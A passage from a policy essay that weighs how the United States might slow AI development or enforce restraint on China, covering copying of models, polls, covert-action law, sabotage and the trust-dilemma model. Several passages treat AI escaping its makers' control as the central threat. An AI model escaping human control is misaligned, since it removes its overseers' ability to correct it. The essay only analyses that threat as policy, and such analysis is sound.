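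If copying matters this much, the six-month estimate may be too pessimistic about an American pause. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and, without new American models to learn from, would advance at a fraction *f* of their present speed. They would catch up in 6/*f* months, which is six months at full speed, a year at half speed, and five years at a tenth of the speed. Chip controls would presumably lower *f* further.

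Nobody has measured *f*, and it could be close to 1. Chinese companies employ capable researchers who invent new methods. Copying may explain how these companies catch up cheaply, but that doesn't show they would stall at the frontier. They are also trying to automate their research. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. If that succeeds, *f* could rise during the pause. A simpler objection is that American companies could make copying harder through better security and stricter checks on customers, without stopping their own research.

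Even with a favorable *f*, the United States would gain little more than time. Five years is short compared with the decades that MIRI's proposed halt might last. A president who stopped first would therefore be betting on reaching an agreement before the lead ran out, or would need to hold China back by pressure. Until then, the United States would be enforcing restraint alone, mainly against its own industry.

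### The case against slowing at all

Trump's claim that the dangers "won't happen" is the weakest part of his case, because he gave no reason for it and the people building the systems disagree. OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling up at top speed.

People can reject that claim and still oppose a slowdown. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thinks an authoritarian government could use it for conquest and total control at home. He also argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", since a developer in a tight race has no time to be careful. On this view, the safest thing the United States can do now is get further ahead. Another argument is that a slowdown would certainly delay medicines and lose business,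 while the disaster it is meant to prevent is a forecast.

But a lead only makes AI safer if the leader is willing to give up some of it to be careful. Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, the country would risk less by slowing down now than it would in a close race, but Trump argued against slowing down. Also, if the danger is that AI escapes its makers' control, the country that builds it first gains very little. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, the government should not let them build something more advanced.

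Companies may have selfish reasons to want rules for themselves. The leading AI companies would save money by agreeing to slow development, and an antitrust waiver would let them do so legally. New competitors might also struggle to meet the requirements. These are good reasons to have outsiders design the rules, but they don't refute the warning. The employees who signed the July letter had less to gain from a cartel than their employers did.

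The call to slow down left open how much the companies would give up. Amodei and Altman committed to evaluators, but they proposed the slowdown for the whole industry. Musk, Altman and Amodei can each say sincerely that they would slow down if the others did. The senators applied the same condition to China, but a single government could regulate these companies.

### What people say they want

Most Americans like the idea of slower AI. AP-NORC published a poll in October 2026 under the title "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". Earlier polls had pointed the same way:

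- In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.
- In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

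These majorities are too large for question wording to account for all of them. But the questions present restraint with almost no drawbacks. The phrase "more slowly" doesn't specify how much more slowly, who would lose money, or what China would be doing in the meantime. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may only be uneasy about it, and would not necessarily give up a pay raise to slow it down.

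Mentioning other countries does change answers about AI weapons. In a 2018 Brookings Institution survey, 30% said the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39% said it should not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favor and 25% against. Gallup has since also found more support for American AI weapons if other countries build them. The majority for slowing AI might shrink in a similar way if people learned that China had refused to join. But it might not, because a second uncontrollable AI is no defense against the first, whereas a weapon has an obvious use against an enemy's weapon.

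The closest test of this was a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors caution. Time reported the following month that three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". That is encouraging for advocates of restraint, because respondents chose caution over winning the race. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which hardly anyone would oppose, and respondents weren't told that China would pull ahead.

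The same poll asked about imposing limits on other countries. Half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. This is evidence that many Americans like the idea of their country enforcing AI restraint. But the question did not specify how Washington would enforce its requirements on a government that ignored them, or what enforcement would cost.

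No one appears to have published a poll or experiment on whether Americans would accept a costly slowdown if China openly refused one, or on their views on using force to stop a foreign AI project. Researchers could test both fairly cheaply. In one experiment, all respondents would read that a pause will cost the average household, say, $500 a year. Half would then read that China has agreed to an inspected pause, and half that it has refused. A second experiment could describe a strike on a foreign data center and vary the expected retaliation and the number of allies taking part.

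### Who would pay for slower AI

A slowdown would hurt voters differently from a war. Nobody would die in combat. Technology companies and their shareholders, including workers with retirement savings in index funds, would lose money first. Most people would never notice if the slowdown made a medicine arrive three years late.

Some voters might even expect slowing AI to save them money. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was about household power bills. A person who wants fewer data centers nearby will tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and may vote for a candidate who promises to stop it.

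That support would help to pass restraint at home, but it probably wouldn't carry over to enforcement abroad, because stopping a data center in China wouldn't lower Americans' electricity bills the way stopping one in Virginia might lower its neighbors'. Voters with this motive have no particular reason to pay for inspectors, sabotage or air strikes. Those who lose money in a domestic slowdown might press Washington either to make China stop as well or to end the slowdown.

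## How a campaign against a rival AI project would differ from these cases

A rival AI project would most likely be in China, which could hurt Americans in their own country. Iraq, the Houthis and the Syrian government had little ability to do that. Iran did it mainly by raising gasoline prices, and even that became an election issue.

### What China could do in return

Beijing already used trade as leverage in 2025, when it withheld rare-earth magnets. After an attack on a Chinese data center, it could withhold much more, because American factories and drugmakers also depend on Chinese parts and ingredients.

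China could also attack American computers. In February 2024, US security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese government had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services such as power and water in a crisis.

The worst possibility is war with a nuclear-armed state. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. Some strategists disagree and expect superintelligence to make nuclear deterrence obsolete. If Fearon is right, China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese lead in AI would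 also be less dangerous to the United States than supporters of a strike on China's AI project believe. His argument is less reassuring if the main fear is that the AI will escape its makers' control.

The threat of retaliation makes lasting support less likely than in any of the earlier cases. That threat would matter much less if China had joined the United States in a coalition, as MIRI proposes, because the targets would then be weaker countries.

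### Polls on defending Taiwan

Pollsters have often asked whether Americans would support defending Taiwan, which would also mean risking a war with China. The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In June 2025, nearly 80% of Americans supported military action after hearing reasons for it (Taipei Times, 2025). Late that year, 60% told the Reagan Institute that they would commit US forces if China invaded (Bloomberg Government, *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades*, 2025), up from 48% a year earlier (Washington Times, 2025).

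Support for aiding Taiwan is lower when poll questions mention troops or danger. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) asked about sending troops and about using the navy to break a blockade. Defense Priorities' *Poll* (2024) asked about defending Taiwan given the potential costs. Defense Priorities favors using the military less, so its wording may have encouraged caution. Boyer's *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (2026) reports a more recent Economist/YouGov poll.

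| Date | Poll | Proposed action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Defense Priorities | Defend Taiwan, given the potential costs | 30% | 37% |
| 2025 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Send troops to help fight off an invasion | 43% | 51% |
| 2025 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Break a blockade, even if this might start a direct conflict with China | 47% | 47% |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | Use force to protect Taiwan | 35% | 24% |

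Opinion also changes over time, so the fairest comparison uses polls from a single year. In 2024 polls, 48% of respondents would commit forces, 36% would send troops, and 30% would defend Taiwan given the costs. The polls used different samples and answer choices, but the 18-point gap between the first and last figures is large enough to suggest that a majority for fighting China would shrink once people considered the costs.

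Americans are much more willing to help Taiwan without fighting. In the Chicago Council's survey, 71% favored sanctions on China and 63% favored sending Taiwan more arms. But in the Defense Priorities poll, 66% said the United States should require Taiwan to invest more in its own defense before making any commitment to it.

Deaths don't always reduce support. An article reposted by Vandenbroeck describes an experiment in which 2,000 Americans imagined a Chinese attack on a US aircraft carrier. Among those who read that 250 sailors died, 57% supported striking back at Chinese forces, compared with 51% of those who read that nobody died. Chinese retaliation for an American strike might therefore rally the public for a while, but in the experiment China attacked first. After an American strike on a data center, many voters would blame the president for provoking China, as many blamed Trump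 for the price of gas.

Americans would probably be less willing to support attacking an AI project than defending Taiwan, because Taiwan would be the victim of an invasion. Pew Research Center's *Testing survey questions about a hypothetical military conflict between China and Taiwan* (2023) warns that opinion can depend on who seems to be the aggressor. In a strike on an AI project, the United States would seem to be the aggressor.

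Support expressed before a crisis is also unreliable. According to an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, half of Americans in July 2021 favored sending troops to Ukraine if Russia invaded the rest of the country. Six months after the invasion, only 38% did. *Nonpartisans and Attitudes on Military Intervention* (2024), a survey experiment on Taiwan, found that additional information also lowered support for sending troops, but only among people who identified with neither party.

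### A danger voters can't see

Voters could watch the Iraqi army occupy Kuwait, but a dangerous training run would take place inside what looked like an ordinary building full of computers. If the United States bombed that building, the most visible result would be the damage.

Experts disagree about how easily even governments could identify such a project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue against racing to build superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Both could be right, since a superintelligence project might be far larger than most military AI projects. But in either case voters would have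 to trust the intelligence agencies, and many remember that the agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons.

People can support acting against a danger they have not seen. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively*, 72% of respondents backed preventive action to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. But Americans have known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and they have no such picture of superintelligence. The Iran war also showed that support in a poll may mean little once the fighting starts.

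A serious AI incident could change public opinion as quickly as September 11 did, though that change faded within a few years. If a Chinese system shut down American hospitals, voters would have someone abroad to blame, but they would be more likely to demand restraint at home if an American company's system did it. If AI escaped human control without an earlier, smaller disaster, public alarm would come too late to help.

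### Who has to approve a secret attack

A president could avoid asking voters at all by choosing sabotage. American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The current rules date mostly from 1991, after the Iran–Contra scandal, and work roughly like this:

1. The president signs a "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. In an emergency, he can approve it orally and put it in writing within 48 hours.
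2. The finding names the agencies involved. It can't approve an operation after the fact, or permit a violation of the Constitution or federal law.
3. The administration normally informs the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders.
4. Members can object in private and refuse money in later budgets, but they can't veto the operation.

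Military hackers often need no presidential finding, because the law exempts "traditional military activities". In 2018 Congress clarified that this exemption can cover secret military operations in cyberspace, including those that are part of an approved military plan or defend against cyberattacks. The Pentagon must generally tell the armed services committees about sensitive operations within 48 hours. Under a presidential memorandum from the same year, the defense secretary could approve some operations without sending each one through a long White House review.

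Only a few dozen members of Congress might therefore know about a campaign of sabotage, and none would have to vote for it in public. The need for such a vote stopped Obama's strike on Syria.

### What happens when the secret comes out

Exposing a covert policy doesn't always end it. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and two years later the New York Times reported that Obama had ordered attacks using it. Members of both parties were angrier about the leak than about the sabotage. A retired general, James Cartwright, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters, and Obama pardoned him.

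By contrast, the Senate condemned the CIA's mining of Nicaragua's harbors by 84 votes to 12 after the press reported the agency's role in April 1984. Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, was furious that the CIA had not properly informed him. That October Congress cut off military aid to the Nicaraguan rebels the CIA supported, but restored it two years later.

The CIA's arming of Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union lasted more than a decade, even after it became an open secret. Congress increased the funding, and Saudi Arabia matched it. Most American politicians opposed the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, but they were already divided over Nicaragua. In each case, secrecy seems to have delayed the political argument without determining its outcome.

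The American reaction to sabotage of a Chinese AI project could depend on how the public learned of it. If it came out while Americans were worried about China and had suffered no retaliation, they might approve, as they largely did with Stuxnet. If they learned of it because China had retaliated by causing a blackout, the president would have to explain at the same time why the project was dangerous, why the sabotage had been secret and why the power was out. China might also choose when to publish its evidence, perhaps just before an election.

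Beijing might prefer to keep quiet about sabotage. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington concealed what it knew, partly to avoid pressure for a wider war. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that hidden attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. That makes sabotage safer for the attacker than an air strike.

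A hidden campaign also does little to deter other governments, and the president can't publicly ask allies to share the burden. Partners can still contribute secretly, as Saudi Arabia did with money for Afghanistan.

### No natural end

Unlike the Gulf War, enforcement would have no clear stopping point, because a government that gives up an AI project can start it again. Enforcement may also become harder with time, since better methods let developers do the same work with less hardware. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project would need one thirty-second as much after five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller data centers. Restraint that also slowed AI research would reduce this problem.

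A long effort can lose public support even when no American troops are fighting and the aggressor is obvious, as aid to Ukraine shows. According to the Atlantic Council article, 79% of Americans favored military aid in March 2022 and 52% did three years later. Support among Republicans fell by 50 percentage points.

A campaign lasting decades would be hard to sustain because it would have to survive several presidential elections. Suppose each election has an 85% chance of producing a president who will continue it. Over twenty years there are five elections, so the chance of an unbroken effort is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Even at 95% per election, it is only about 77%. These percentages are invented, and an agency with its own staff and budget might keep the campaign going under an unsympathetic president. But a gap in enforcement would matter more here than in most policies, because a rival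 might need only a few years to finish its project.

### Restraining others but not oneself

If the United States kept building more powerful AI while attacking foreign projects, other governments would ask why the rule didn't apply to Americans. Katzke and Futerman explain why their objection would go beyond hypocrisy. They start from two assumptions used to justify an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, Chinese leaders should see an American project as a threat to their country's survival, since it could make their nuclear deterrent useless. They would have reason to steal the work, or to attack data centers and chip factories before the system was finished.

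Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, hardware and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful.

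They model the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint if the other will also hold back. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a government believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected score is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

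That threshold depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, restraint would be better only when *p* was above 50%. At 10 or more, restraint would never be better. People who trust the United States to control superintelligence and use it well would score racing alone high. Katzke and Futerman score it low because the winner might lose control of the system, and because the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

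They also give an example in which building it anyway is rational. A government thinks there is a 10% chance that its own system will escape control, but a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it doesn't. If it cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. An American president could defend a double standard this way, but a Chinese leader could make the same calculation.

In American politics, the double standard might help at first. It would spare American companies and attract politicians who mainly want to beat China, as chip controls do. But allies would be less willing to share the burden, because they would be risking Chinese retaliation to protect an American lead. The double standard could eventually cause trouble at home too, because a president who tells voters that a data center in China is dangerous enough to bomb will find it hard to explain why a similar one in Texas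 is safe.

### Controls, sabotage and strikes compared

The first two columns of this table are based mainly on existing law and past cases. The last column is inference, because the United States has never openly attacked another country's AI project.

| Form of enforcement | Who pays | Who must consent | How long support might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chip and equipment companies, and other industries if China retaliates | The administration, under existing law. Allies that make chips or tools must cooperate for full effect | Ten years or more, but with exemptions and trades along the way |
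| Covert sabotage | Taxpayers, through classified budgets, and possibly the victims of retaliation | The president or, for some military operations, the defense secretary. Congress gets notice and controls the money | Years, if it stays hidden or does Americans no visible harm |
| Open strikes | Service members, taxpayers and consumers, and potentially anyone in a war with China | In practice the president at the start, then Congress for money. Allies if the military needs their bases | Perhaps weeks or months against China. Single raids on a weaker country could recur for years |

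Party politics could widen the difference in public support between controls and force. Experiments in Nachman (2025), *Can Taiwan survive partisanship?*, suggest that partisan messages may change Americans' support for military policy toward Taiwan but not for economic policy. If the same is true of AI, an opposition leader could weaken support for a bombing campaign much more easily than for a chip embargo.

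Export controls and secret sabotage, which need less public support, could also make strikes less necessary. If export controls prevent a country from replacing its chips, each act of sabotage delays its project for longer. But a president who relied on these methods for years would have done little to prepare voters for an open attack, and might have to ask for their support just after both methods had failed.
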